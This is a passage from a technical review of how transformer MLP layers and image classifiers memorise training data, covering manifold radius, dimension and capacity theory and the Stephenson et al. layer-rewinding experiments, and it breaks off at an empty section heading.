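# Memorisation in transformer MLP layers and its relation to feature manifold radius and dimension

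## Memorisation, feed-forward layers and feature manifolds

Memorisation means that a model's weights hold information about particular training examples, beyond the general rules that many examples share. Neural networks usually learn both. A language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, learns grammar from a vast number of sentences, but it also learns the capital of France and the exact wording of common software licences. Developers want a model to store facts, since it would be of little use without them, but they would prefer it not to memorise private details and long stretches of copyrighted text, which it can also reproduce.

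Most large language models are transformers, and much of the research on how they store memorised items focuses on the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Another line of research, developed mainly in image recognition, studies memorisation through geometry. It treats a network's activations for one class of inputs as a cloud of points, and measures how large the cloud is and in how many directions it spreads. If this approach also works for transformers, researchers should be able to use these measurements to learn something about what an MLP layer has memorised.

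### The MLP layer and its place in a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. In the language models based on it, each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions. In "The capital of France is", for example, it can bring information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model predicts the next word. The MLP layer processes each position separately, with the same weights at every position.

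Neither layer overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales the vectors, a block changes the stream x at one position twice:

x → x + Attention(x, and the streams at other positions)

x → x + MLP(x)

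At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. A contribution stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The layers also have to share a limited number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below have about a hundred times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions.

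The plain MLP layer has two weight matrices:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

W₁ expands the vector, σ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and W₂ projects the result back to the original size. The 2017 model expanded the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, and its σ was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It also added constant offsets, or biases, which many later models drop. The two matrices contain about 2.1 million weights, twice as many as an attention layer of the same model.

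The formula is easier to interpret one hidden unit at a time:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) uᵢ

Here wᵢ is the i-th row of W₁ and uᵢ is the i-th column of W₂. When the incoming vector x points in the direction wᵢ, the product wᵢ·x is large and the layer adds a large amount of uᵢ to the stream. With ReLU, the unit adds nothing when the product is negative. The unit can be read as a memory, with wᵢ as the address and uᵢ as the content, and researchers pursued this interpretation from 2020 onwards.

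Many current models use a gated version instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix with two and multiplied their outputs together. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, write the gated layer as

MLP(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx))

where ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The factor σ(Gx) works as a gate: where it is close to zero, the hidden unit contributes almost nothing, whatever the value of Ax. Since there are now three matrices, Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the number of weights the same. The loss on unseen text still fell, from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with the variant SwiGLU. He had no explanation for the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since become standard in open models, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2,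 Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as examples. The change matters for research on memorisation because a gated unit responds to two directions of its input, one from A and one from G, and a result about plain layers may need fresh work before it holds for gated ones.

### Three kinds of memorisation

Researchers use the word for at least three different things, and a finding about one of them often fails for another.

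**Label-noise memorisation.** If an image classifier learns to label a picture of a cat "dog" because the picture was randomly given that label in training, it has to rely on something peculiar to the picture, since no general rule about cats or dogs leads to that answer. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, randomly relabelled a fraction of their training images and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) or until accuracy on the training set exceeded 99%. Comparing accuracy on the relabelled training images with chance, which is 1% for 100 classes, shows whether the network has memorised them.

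The method goes back to Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained standard image classifiers as usual. One of their networks was an MLP with three hidden layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 100% training accuracy with both the true and the random labels. Its accuracy on new images was 52.39% after training on true labels and 10.48%, about chance, after training on random ones. A larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, and training took only a little longer than with true labels.

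Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden ReLU layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d dimensions. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line and gives each input its own hidden unit, with a threshold just before that input. It then sets the output weights from left to right, so that each one corrects the output for the next input. This does not require inputs with the same label to be similar.

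At the time, the usual explanation for why networks do well on new data was that training could reach only fairly simple functions. A network that can fit random labels is evidently not restricted in that way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still makes the same point, that networks generalise on natural data even though the set of functions training can reach is not simple.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) defined memorisation as "the behavior exhibited by DNNs [deep neural networks] trained on noise" and found that networks behave differently on real data. In one test, they trained an MLP for a single epoch from 100 different random initialisations. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run, as expected if only some examples fit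 a shared pattern. With noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty.

Their own results had already shown a weakness in this definition. When the images were real and only the labels were random, the examples still differed in difficulty more than chance would produce, so the network was making some use of patterns the images shared. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) showed more precisely that training on random labels aligns the main directions of variation in the weights with those in the data, which can help when the network later trains on new images. Some of the change in the network during random-label training is therefore ordinary learning about the inputs, and comparing the network before and after training does not separate this from memorisation.

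**Factual memorisation.** A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has stored an association between two things, and should be able to use it however the question is worded. Garcia and colleagues formalise a fact as a map from a key vector, representing the question, to a value vector, representing the answer. A feed-forward layer has stored the fact if its output for that key matches the right value better than any other value.

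Researchers can test a whole model for memorisation by asking it questions, but it is hard to know what the model saw in training. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about invented events. They trained models on these documents and asked questions that a strong model could not answer without having seen them. A correct answer therefore has to come from the training, though the researchers caution that a model may partly be exploiting the general character of the fictional texts rather than individual facts in them.

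A wrong answer shows that a model failed to recall a fact when asked in one particular way, but the fact may still be in its weights. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, changing only the name of the person or thing in the question. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but gave actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In other cases, the model failed with the title of the Wikipedia article and succeeded with an alias. The phrasing of the question matters at least as much. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on world capitals with a contradictory statement in the prompt, and found that wording alone could shift how often a model gave its memorised answer by up to 80 percentage points.

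**Verbatim memorisation.** A model given the opening of a widely copied software licence may continue the text word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that 28 of a set of 191 memorised passages from GPT-2 were licences, terms of use or copyright notices.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the standard test for memorisation in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, prompted with the k tokens that precede the string in the training data, reproduces it exactly when picking the most likely token at every step. They tested strings of 50 tokens. Other studies use different lengths, such as the 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024).

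A model can produce a string from its training data without having memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can multiply may produce the number without having stored the sentence. The test therefore needs a baseline, so Carlini and colleagues ran the same prompts through a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on a different collection of text. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for the model that had trained on the passages.

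*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 similar passages written after that data ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent memorisation was due to predictable text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes long matches much stronger evidence of memorisation than short ones. Cooper and colleagues think that Morris and colleagues go too far in doubting extraction as evidence, and this criticism seems right when unseen text is used as a baseline.

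The test can also miss memorised sequences when the prompt is short. Carlini and colleagues found that a model with six billion parameters reproduced 33% of the test sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

Factual and verbatim memorisation can diverge even within one training run. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that when fictional documents made up half or all of the training data, models memorised them verbatim without ever improving on related documents. When fictional documents made up only 5% of the data, the models did improve on related ones. Lists that stated the invented facts in the most compact form helped question answering least.

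### Class manifolds and flat boundaries

Of the three, label noise lends itself best to geometry, because every training example belongs to a class. Feed a classifier a picture and read off the activations at some layer: the result is a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Do this for many pictures of cats and the points form a cloud. That cloud is the class manifold for "cat" at that layer. (In mathematics a manifold is a smooth surface of some dimension. Here the word covers any such set of points, and Stephenson and colleagues worked with 50 per class.)

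Two clouds of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can pass between them, leaving each cloud entirely on its own side. The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. Two clusters side by side are linearly separable, but a cluster surrounded by a ring of points is not separable from the ring, however wide the gap between them. A classifier's last layer draws flat boundaries between classes, because it computes one weighted sum of the activations for each class and picks the largest. The earlier layers therefore have to make the clouds linearly separable.

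How easily the clouds can be separated depends in part on their radius and dimension. Radius is a cloud's size relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and a smaller radius leaves more room for a boundary. Dimension is the number of directions in which the cloud extends. A rod-shaped cloud blocks a boundary that cuts across it but not one that runs alongside it, whereas a ball of the same radius blocks boundaries in every direction. Both quantities describe the part of the cloud that a separating boundary would meet, so points deep inside have little effect on them.

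Random labels make manifold geometry a probe for memorisation, because the same pictures can be grouped into clouds by their true labels or by their random ones. The relabelled cats form a tight cloud wherever the network represents what cats have in common. A cat, a lorry and a tulip all randomly labelled "dog" form a tight cloud only if the network has learned to put those particular pictures together. Stephenson and colleagues compared the two groupings layer by layer and concluded that memorisation happens mainly in the later layers, where the radius and dimension of the randomly labelled clouds shrink.

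All of their networks were convolutional image classifiers (VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-18), not transformers. Experiments would need to test whether the account holds for the MLP layers of transformers, and there are reasons to expect difficulties. The link between France and Paris is a single association with no class of examples behind it, although one could build a cloud from many wordings of the question. A licence text is even harder to treat as a class, because the right next token changes at every position. The residual stream after a block also contains what both attention and the MLP added, so a cloud that has shrunk by that point does not show which of them shrank it.

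*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) surveyed conflicting evidence on where networks memorise. Most studies of mislabelled images pointed to deep layers, though one found the responsible units scattered throughout the network. For facts in language models, different groups had identified the lower, middle and final layers, while the first results on verbatim text pointed to the lower layers. These studies differed in the kind of memorisation, the type of network and the method, so it is hard to tell what caused the disagreement.

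## How manifold radius and dimension measure separability

The radius and dimension that Stephenson and colleagues measured come from a theory of how many objects a flat boundary can separate into two randomly assigned groups. The theory first covered single points, and researchers extended it to clouds of points fifty years later.

### From points to clouds

Take P points in a space of N dimensions and label each of them +1 or −1. There are 2ᴾ ways to do this, known as dichotomies. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the dichotomies that a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

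C(P, N) = 2 × [sum of "P − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to N − 1]

The count is the same wherever the points lie, as long as every set of N or fewer of them is linearly independent. Dividing it by 2ᴾ gives the fraction of dichotomies that are separable, which equals the chance of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This fraction is one half at P = 2N. With N = 10, a hyperplane can separate about 91% of the dichotomies of 15 points and 15% of those of 25 points. With N = 100, the figures for 150 and 250 points are over 99.9% and under 0.1%. The limit in a large space is therefore sharp, at about 2N points, or a capacity P/N of 2.

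Elizabeth Gardner, a physicist, extended this result in 1988 to boundaries that must keep a minimum distance, the margin κ, from every point. She calculated the volume of the set of boundaries that satisfy the requirement, and found the load P/N at which it shrinks to nothing:

1/α₀(κ) = ⟨max(0, κ − z)²⟩ = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)

Here z is a standard normal random variable, the angle brackets denote an average, φ is the normal density, and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The unit of distance is the standard deviation of a random point's distance from the boundary.

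Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, derive the formula in a few lines. The vector w, perpendicular to the boundary, is a weighted sum of the points. Suppose the other points put a given point at distance z on its correct side. If z exceeds κ, the point contributes nothing to w. Otherwise it contributes enough to make up the shortfall, κ − z. The squared length of w is the sum of the P squared shortfalls, and fixing it at N gives the formula. The argument wrongly treats the points and their contributions as independent, but Clark and Sompolinsky show that a symmetry in the problem makes the answer correct. With κ = 0, half the points fall short and the squared shortfall averages 1/2 over all points, which recovers Cover's capacity of 2. A margin of 1 reduces the capacity to about 0.52.

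*Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2015) replaced the points with line segments and balls, and *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extended the analysis to clouds of any shape. All the points in a cloud share a label, so P clouds have 2ᴾ dichotomies, however many points they contain. Manifold capacity, α, is the critical value of P/N below which a hyperplane can separate the clouds for nearly all dichotomies, and above which it can do so for almost none. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) states it this way. The appendix of Stephenson and colleagues reverses the two sides, evidently by a slip, since the rest of their paper treats high capacity as a sign of well-separated clouds.

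The capacity α lies between two extremes, depending on the size and shape of the clouds. If every cloud shrinks to a point, α is 2. If every cloud grows until it fills a flat subspace of D dimensions, a boundary can avoid cutting through the clouds only by running parallel to all of them. This uses up D dimensions per cloud, or PD in total, and leaves N − PD in which to separate the P centres. By Cover's result, P can then be at most 2(N − PD), so α = 2/(2D + 1), or about 0.095 for D = 10.

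### Anchor points, radius and dimension

Among the hyperplanes that separate a set of clouds, one has the widest margin. Its perpendicular vector is again a weighted sum, with at most one point from each cloud:

w = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ x̃ᵢ

The yᵢ are the labels, the λᵢ are non-negative weights, and x̃ᵢ is the anchor point of cloud i. If the margin touches the cloud at a corner, the anchor point is that corner. If it touches along an edge or a face, the anchor point lies somewhere on that edge or face, possibly between data points. A cloud far from the boundary has a weight of zero.

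A cloud's anchor point also depends on the positions and labels of all the other clouds. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a cloud of vase images, whose anchor point changes when the boundary separates it from birdhouses instead of cabbages. Across many arrangements of positions and labels, a single cloud's anchor points form a distribution, and the theory defines radius and dimension as averages over it.

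To write these down, rescale the cloud so that its centre is at distance 1 from the origin, and describe each point by its offset s from the centre. A random vector t, with one normally distributed component for each direction in which the cloud extends, stands for the influence of the other clouds. A further random number, t₀, does the same for the direction of the centre. Each draw of t and t₀ determines one anchor point, with offset s̃. The formulas in the appendix of Stephenson and colleagues are then:

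R² = ⟨‖s̃‖²⟩

D = ⟨(t·ŝ)²⟩, where ŝ = s̃/‖s̃‖

1/α = ⟨max(0, t₀ + t·s̃)² / (1 + ‖s̃‖²)⟩

From here on, D means this effective dimension. The radius R is the typical distance from the centre to an anchor point.

The dimension is the average of (t·ŝ)². In a ball, the anchor point lies in the direction of t, so (t·ŝ)² is the full squared length of t, which averages to the number of directions in the ball. In a rod, ŝ always points along the rod, so only one component of t counts and the dimension is 1. The capacity formula modifies Gardner's average squared shortfall by including t·s̃, which accounts for how far the cloud extends towards the boundary, and dividing by the squared length of the anchor vector. For a single point, s̃ is zero and the formula reduces to Gardner's result at zero margin.

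Both quantities depend on a cloud's size relative to its distance from the origin, as well as on its shape. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid in 200 dimensions, with ten long axes of length r and 190 axes a tenth as long. While r is below about 0.3, the dimension stays at about 14, because the short axes hardly affect the boundary. As r increases, the short axes affect the boundary more, and the dimension climbs towards 200. A network could therefore lower both the radius and the dimension of a class by moving it further from the origin, without changing the cloud's shape.

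Manifold dimension also differs from intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set locally. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it can wind through many directions, and a separating boundary may have to account for all of them.

### The ball formula

When a cloud extends in many directions, t·s̃ varies little from one draw to the next and stays close to R√D. The cloud then has nearly the same capacity as a ball of radius R and dimension D, and the average becomes a formula that anyone can calculate:

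1/α = [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)] / (1 + R²), with κ = R√D

The top line is Gardner's formula again. To avoid the ball, the boundary has to pass about R√D from its centre, so the ball's extent acts as a margin. Chung and colleagues found the approximation good enough in practice when the dimension is about 5 or more.

Later papers often use a simpler version of the formula. When κ is large, Φ(κ) is close to 1, φ(κ) is close to 0, and the 1 added to κ² makes little difference, so α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D. The table compares the two formulas.

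| Radius R | Dimension D | κ = R√D | Capacity, ball formula | (1 + 1/R²)/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 2 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.24 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

At a radius of R = 1 and a dimension of D = 10, halving either one roughly doubles the capacity. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a rise in capacity alone which of the two has changed, and have to measure both.

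Chung and colleagues' paper on balls also derives the exact capacity without assuming many dimensions, which provides an independent check on the last two rows. At R = 1, the exact capacity is 2/(D + 1), or 0.333 for D = 5 and 0.182 for D = 10, in agreement with the table. Even at D = 1, where the ball is a line segment, the formula that assumes many dimensions gives 1.04, close to the exact value of 1.

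The simpler version is 10% too high in the last row and about 40% too high at R = 0.5. For very small clouds it exceeds 2, which is impossible. It overestimates because 1/R² grows without limit as the cloud shrinks. It is more accurate for the larger clouds that researchers usually find in image networks. With a radius of 0.8 and a dimension of 20, roughly what Cohen and colleagues measured in the last feature layer of AlexNet, it gives 0.128, while the ball formula gives 0.119.

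### The floor for unstructured clouds

A cloud of finitely many points has some capacity even if its points have nothing in common. Suppose we sort MP random points arbitrarily into P clouds of M points each. Separating the clouds means separating all MP points, and because the points are random, the shared labels within each cloud make no difference. Cover's limit then requires MP to be below 2N, so the capacity is α = 2/M.

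With the 50 points per class that Stephenson and colleagues used, the floor is 0.04. A capacity close to that value means the layer does not group the examples by the labels under analysis. Raw capacities are also hard to compare between studies, because using 100 points per class would halve the floor without any change in the network. Cohen and colleagues therefore divided each capacity by the floor, 2/M. They also repeated the analysis with images shuffled between classes, to measure radius and dimension when the grouping is arbitrary.

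### Measuring a layer

In outline, the analysis of one layer goes as follows.

1. Record the layer's activations for M inputs from each of P classes. It matters exactly where in the network one does this. Cohen and colleagues found that a ReLU on its own usually reduces the radius of the clouds but increases their dimension.
2. Average the activations of each class to find its centre xᵢ, and calculate the centre correlation, ρ = ⟨|xᵢ·xⱼ| / (‖xᵢ‖‖xⱼ‖)⟩, over all pairs of different classes.
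3. Project the data into the null spaces of the centres, so that the overlap between centres does not enter the rest of the calculation.
4. Rescale each cloud so that the distance from its centre to the origin is 1.
5. Draw a random vector T = (t, t₀) and find the closest vector V to it that puts every point of the cloud on the correct side of the boundary. This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The difference between V and T is a multiple of the anchor point.
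6. Repeat with new random vectors, and average to obtain the radius, dimension and capacity.

The third step is needed because the theory assumes that the centres point in random directions, whereas the centres of real classes are correlated. Cats and dogs share many features, for example, so their centres are likely to be close together. This helps when the two classes have the same label, but half of all random labellings give them different labels, and on balance the correlation lowers capacity. Cohen and colleagues confirmed this by randomising the centres without changing the shape of each cloud. Capacity rose, especially in the early layers, where the centres had been most correlated.

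A bisection search can also measure capacity directly, without this theory. Each step projects the P clouds onto n random directions, labels the clouds at random many times, and counts how often a separating hyperplane exists. If one exists for more than half of the labellings, the next step uses a smaller n, and otherwise a larger one. The search converges to the critical n, and the capacity is P divided by this value. The search is slow because every step requires fitting many classifiers, but Stephenson and colleagues found that the results matched the theory on their data, and Cohen and colleagues found good agreement across the layers of AlexNet and VGG-16.

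To test the theory further, Cohen and colleagues replaced the clouds with balls of the measured radius and dimension. The capacity stayed close to the original, which supports the claim that these two numbers capture most of what matters about a cloud's shape. When they varied the number of classes, the measured capacity levelled off at around 50 classes. Radius and dimension changed little once the layer had more than several hundred units, so a random sample of a large layer's units is enough to estimate them.

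### Alignment between clouds

Removing the overlap between centres before the analysis is a workaround that discards information about how the clouds lie relative to one another. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the theory that keeps the clouds where they are. Each draw samples one random vector t in the full N-dimensional space and a random labelling, then solves a single quadratic program for all P clouds, which gives an anchor point for each cloud. The average of a cloud's anchor points over all draws serves as its centre, and subtracting this centre from an anchor point leaves the axis part.

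Three new measures follow, each an average over pairs of clouds:

- Centre alignment is the overlap between the centres of two clouds, much like the older centre correlation.
- Axis alignment is the overlap between their axis parts, and is high when the clouds extend in the same directions.
- Centre-axis alignment is the overlap between the centre of one cloud and the axis part of the other.

Chou and colleagues tested the measures on artificial Gaussian clouds whose properties they had set. Higher centre alignment lowered capacity, as before. Higher axis alignment raised it, because a boundary that runs parallel to one cloud's long directions then runs parallel to the others' too. Centre-axis alignment had no such simple effect. The measures also influenced one another. Strong centre alignment increased the measured radius, and strong axis alignment reduced the measured dimension, so a change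 in radius or dimension under this method may partly reflect how the clouds are arranged. In image networks the new information may matter little for capacity, since Cohen and colleagues had found that correlations between the axes had only a small effect there.

The method also redefines radius and dimension. Let a be the squared length of t's projection onto the cone that the anchor points span (all their sums with non-negative weights), and b the same quantity for the axis parts alone. The capacity is exactly P/⟨a⟩. Chou and colleagues define the dimension as ⟨b⟩/P, and the squared radius as the average of a/(b − a). These definitions also lead to α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D, but the approximation here replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, so the errors in the table above do not apply to it. The radius is also a different quantity from the one in the 2021 analysis, so the two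 are not directly comparable.

### What the theory assumes

Capacity measures only linear separability, so a middle layer with low capacity may still contain information about the classes that later nonlinear layers can extract.

The labellings are random and, on average, split the clouds evenly. A classifier with 100 classes instead has to separate each class from the other 99. Chung and colleagues showed that uneven labellings like these are easier. If f is the fraction of clouds with the rarer label, the capacity for single points grows roughly as 1/(f|log f|) when f is small. The capacity for clouds also increases, as long as fR² is much less than 1. For 100 classes and a radius near 1, fR² is about 0.01, so a layer may separate the classes well even if its manifold capacity is modest.

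The formulas are exact only when P and N are both very large, and the ball formula also requires the clouds to have fairly high dimension. The formulas' agreement with direct measurement in particular image networks suggests that those networks are close enough to these conditions, but the formulas need to be checked again for each new architecture.

Capacity also describes only the points in the sample. In 2015 Chung and colleagues explicitly left aside whether a boundary that separates the sampled points would correctly classify new points from the same clouds. Capacity is therefore suited to studying random labels, which a network can fit without learning anything that applies to new images.

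The theory needs discrete classes, which many kinds of data lack. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) extends it to quantities such as an object's position or size, where the readout must produce the right number to within a tolerance. With zero tolerance, the capacity for single random points is 1, compared with 2 for classification, because a linear readout with N weights can match arbitrary values on at most N independent points. For spherical clouds, capacity again falls as the radius or dimension increases.

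## The 2021 experiments on where image networks memorise

Stephenson and colleagues used these measures to follow memorisation through the layers of four networks. They trained VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and another ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In the main experiments, half of the training images had random labels. The CIFAR-100 networks eventually fitted nearly all of the random labels, but the Tiny ImageNet network had memorised only some of them after 1,000 epochs.

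### Four sets of examples

Stephenson and colleagues trained all the networks with the same settings, which they chose for consistency rather than for the best accuracy. They used no weight decay and report no other regularisation, although their VGG-16 specification lists dropout (switching off random units during training) in two linear layers. They repeated the measurements with 10 random seeds, so the initial weights and random labels differed between runs. Each measurement covered 100 classes.

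The analysis compares four sets of examples:

- Unpermuted examples are training images that kept their correct labels.
- Permuted examples are training images with random labels, grouped by those labels.
- Restored examples are the same images as the permuted ones, grouped by their correct labels. The network never saw these labels for them.
- Test examples are new images, grouped by their correct labels.

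With 100 classes, a random draw gives an image its correct label about once in a hundred draws. Stephenson and colleagues left these images in the permuted set so that the labels would carry no information about the images. If there were only three classes, a, b and c, and every relabelled image had to receive a wrong label, the label a would mean that the image belonged to b or c. A network could then use general features of b and c to help predict the label, and memorisation would no longer be the only way to fit the labels.

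### From the best epoch to the last

The accuracy curves show that the networks learn general features first. Early in training, a network assigns many of the relabelled images to their true classes, even though it is being trained to predict their random labels. Its accuracy on the random labels starts to rise later, and then rises quickly.

Stephenson and colleagues therefore measured the clouds at the epoch with the highest test accuracy, which they call the best epoch, and at the last epoch, after memorisation. The table gives the results for the later layers of VGG-16.

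| Examples | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | Radius and dimension fall with depth, capacity rises | Much the same |
| Permuted | Capacity stays near the floor of 0.04 | Radius and dimension fall sharply, capacity rises |
| Restored | Radius and dimension fall with depth, capacity rises | Capacity is lower than at the best epoch |
| Test | No significant difference from restored | Similar to restored |

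At the best epoch, the network processes a relabelled picture of a cat much as it processes a new picture of a cat. The clouds of restored examples become smaller and easier to separate from layer to layer, and no layer shows any trace of the random labels.

By the last epoch, the capacity of the permuted clouds rises abruptly at the twelfth of the network's 13 convolutional layers (number 16 in the paper, which also counts pooling layers), and their radius and dimension drop. In the later layers, the restored clouds lose some of the separability they gained in the earlier ones, which Stephenson and colleagues describe as tangling the true classes again. The early layers hardly change between the two epochs and still group the relabelled images by what they show.

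The other networks followed this pattern with some differences. In ResNet-18, the permuted clouds became separable only in the last two layers analysed on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, their capacity stayed at the floor in all earlier layers. The effect was weaker in AlexNet and appeared in the last three layers. AlexNet also took many more epochs to memorise the labels, and even at its best epoch the capacity of the correctly grouped clouds fell in the last two layers. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's smaller size may explain the weaker effect.

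Stephenson and colleagues measured the convolutional layers inside ResNet-18's blocks but left out the skip connections, to keep the comparison with the other networks fair. This omission matters for transformers because skip connections add a block's input to its output, much as a transformer's residual stream does. The results therefore describe what individual layers compute and do not directly measure a running sum like the residual stream.

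They also varied the share of relabelled images from none to all. In the first and middle layers of the three CIFAR-100 networks, the capacity of the permuted clouds stayed near the floor at every share, and the other three sets all had about the same capacity. In the final layer, the capacity of the test clouds fell as the share of random labels grew.

### Which labels the clouds shrink around

Radius and dimension also fall during ordinary learning. At the best epoch, before the network has fitted the random labels, the unpermuted, restored and test clouds all shrink with depth. In VGG-16, the unpermuted clouds in the later layers are small and low-dimensional both at this epoch and after the network has memorised thousands of random labels, so measuring them alone would not show that memorisation had occurred.

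The evidence for memorisation comes from comparing the permuted clouds with the restored ones. This comparison requires examples whose training labels are known to be random, which ordinary datasets do not include.

The geometry also cannot distinguish learning from memorisation for correctly labelled images, since both move an image towards the same cloud. At the last epoch, the unpermuted clouds in the final layer were easier to separate than the test clouds, although both consist of correctly labelled images. The network may have memorised some of the correctly labelled images too, but the geometry alone does not show how much of the gap comes from this.

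### Rewinding single layers

Measurements of activations show in which layers the clouds change, but not whether the weights of those layers cause the memorisation. To test this, Stephenson and colleagues took a fully trained network and reset one layer's weights to their values at an earlier epoch, leaving the other layers unchanged. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer had done a similar experiment in 2019, but reset layers only to their initial values.

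In VGG-16, rewinding the last convolutional layer recovered most of the lost test accuracy, bringing the network to more than 90% of the accuracy of the best early-stopped one. Rewinding an early layer gave no such benefit, and test accuracy only approached its final value as the rewind epoch moved later. The later layers evidently first learned weights that generalised well, and then moved to weights that memorised.

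The other two networks gave similar results. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy, and in ResNet-18, rewinding had an effect in the last two layers. The best epoch to rewind ResNet-18's final layer to was epoch 0, which means the network classified new images more accurately with that layer's random initial weights than with its trained ones.

This is stronger evidence than the geometry because it comes from changing the network and observing the result. It shows that the memorised labels depend on the late convolutional weights, and that the network keeps most of its ability to handle new images without the final values of those weights. It does not show that those weights alone hold the memorised labels. VGG-16 ends with three linear layers, which contain about 57% of its weights according to the sizes listed in the paper, and these layers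 kept their final values during the experiment. They may well have stored part of what was needed to produce the random labels, and stopped producing them because their input had changed. Leaving these layers unchanged is unfortunate for a study of MLP layers, since they are the part of VGG-16 that most resembles an MLP.

The geometry of the activations stabilises in the early layers first, but the weights of the early layers take longer to reach their final state than those of the later layers. This may be because the later layers keep adapting to the exact output of the early ones, so an older version of the early layers no longer works with them, even if it separates the classes just as well.

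### A five-layer feed-forward network

In the one experiment without convolutions in the paper's appendix, Stephenson and colleagues trained a network on artificial data, again with half the labels random. The network had five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each and about 5.2 million weights, over a hundred times the number of training points, so it had ample capacity to memorise.

Each class was a sphere of points in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The centres came in pairs on opposite sides of the origin, with each pair at right angles to all the others. A flat boundary can separate such spheres only if their radius is below 1, and the experiment used a radius of 5. For any two classes, only the direction joining their centres carries linearly readable information about a point's class. Along every other direction, the points of each class average to zero.

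At the best epoch, the results resembled those for images. The unpermuted, restored and test clouds became easier to separate with depth, while the permuted clouds barely did. After memorisation, the permuted clouds became more separable from layer 2 onwards. The separability of the restored clouds rose at first and then levelled off in the last three layers, while the test clouds had very little separability left.

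The feed-forward network also memorised more in its later layers, but the change began less than halfway through, whereas in VGG-16 it was confined to the end. The test clouds also did much worse than the restored ones, which had not happened in VGG-16. The data may explain some of these differences, as the spheres lack the hierarchical structure of photographs, in which edges combine into shapes and shapes into objects. Still, this network is the closest in the paper to a transformer's MLP layer, and it gives the weakest support for a sharp boundary between general early layers and memorising late ones. The resemblance is limited, because each of the network's layers replaces its input, with no attention between layers and no residual stream to carry earlier results forward.

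### What remains of the true classes

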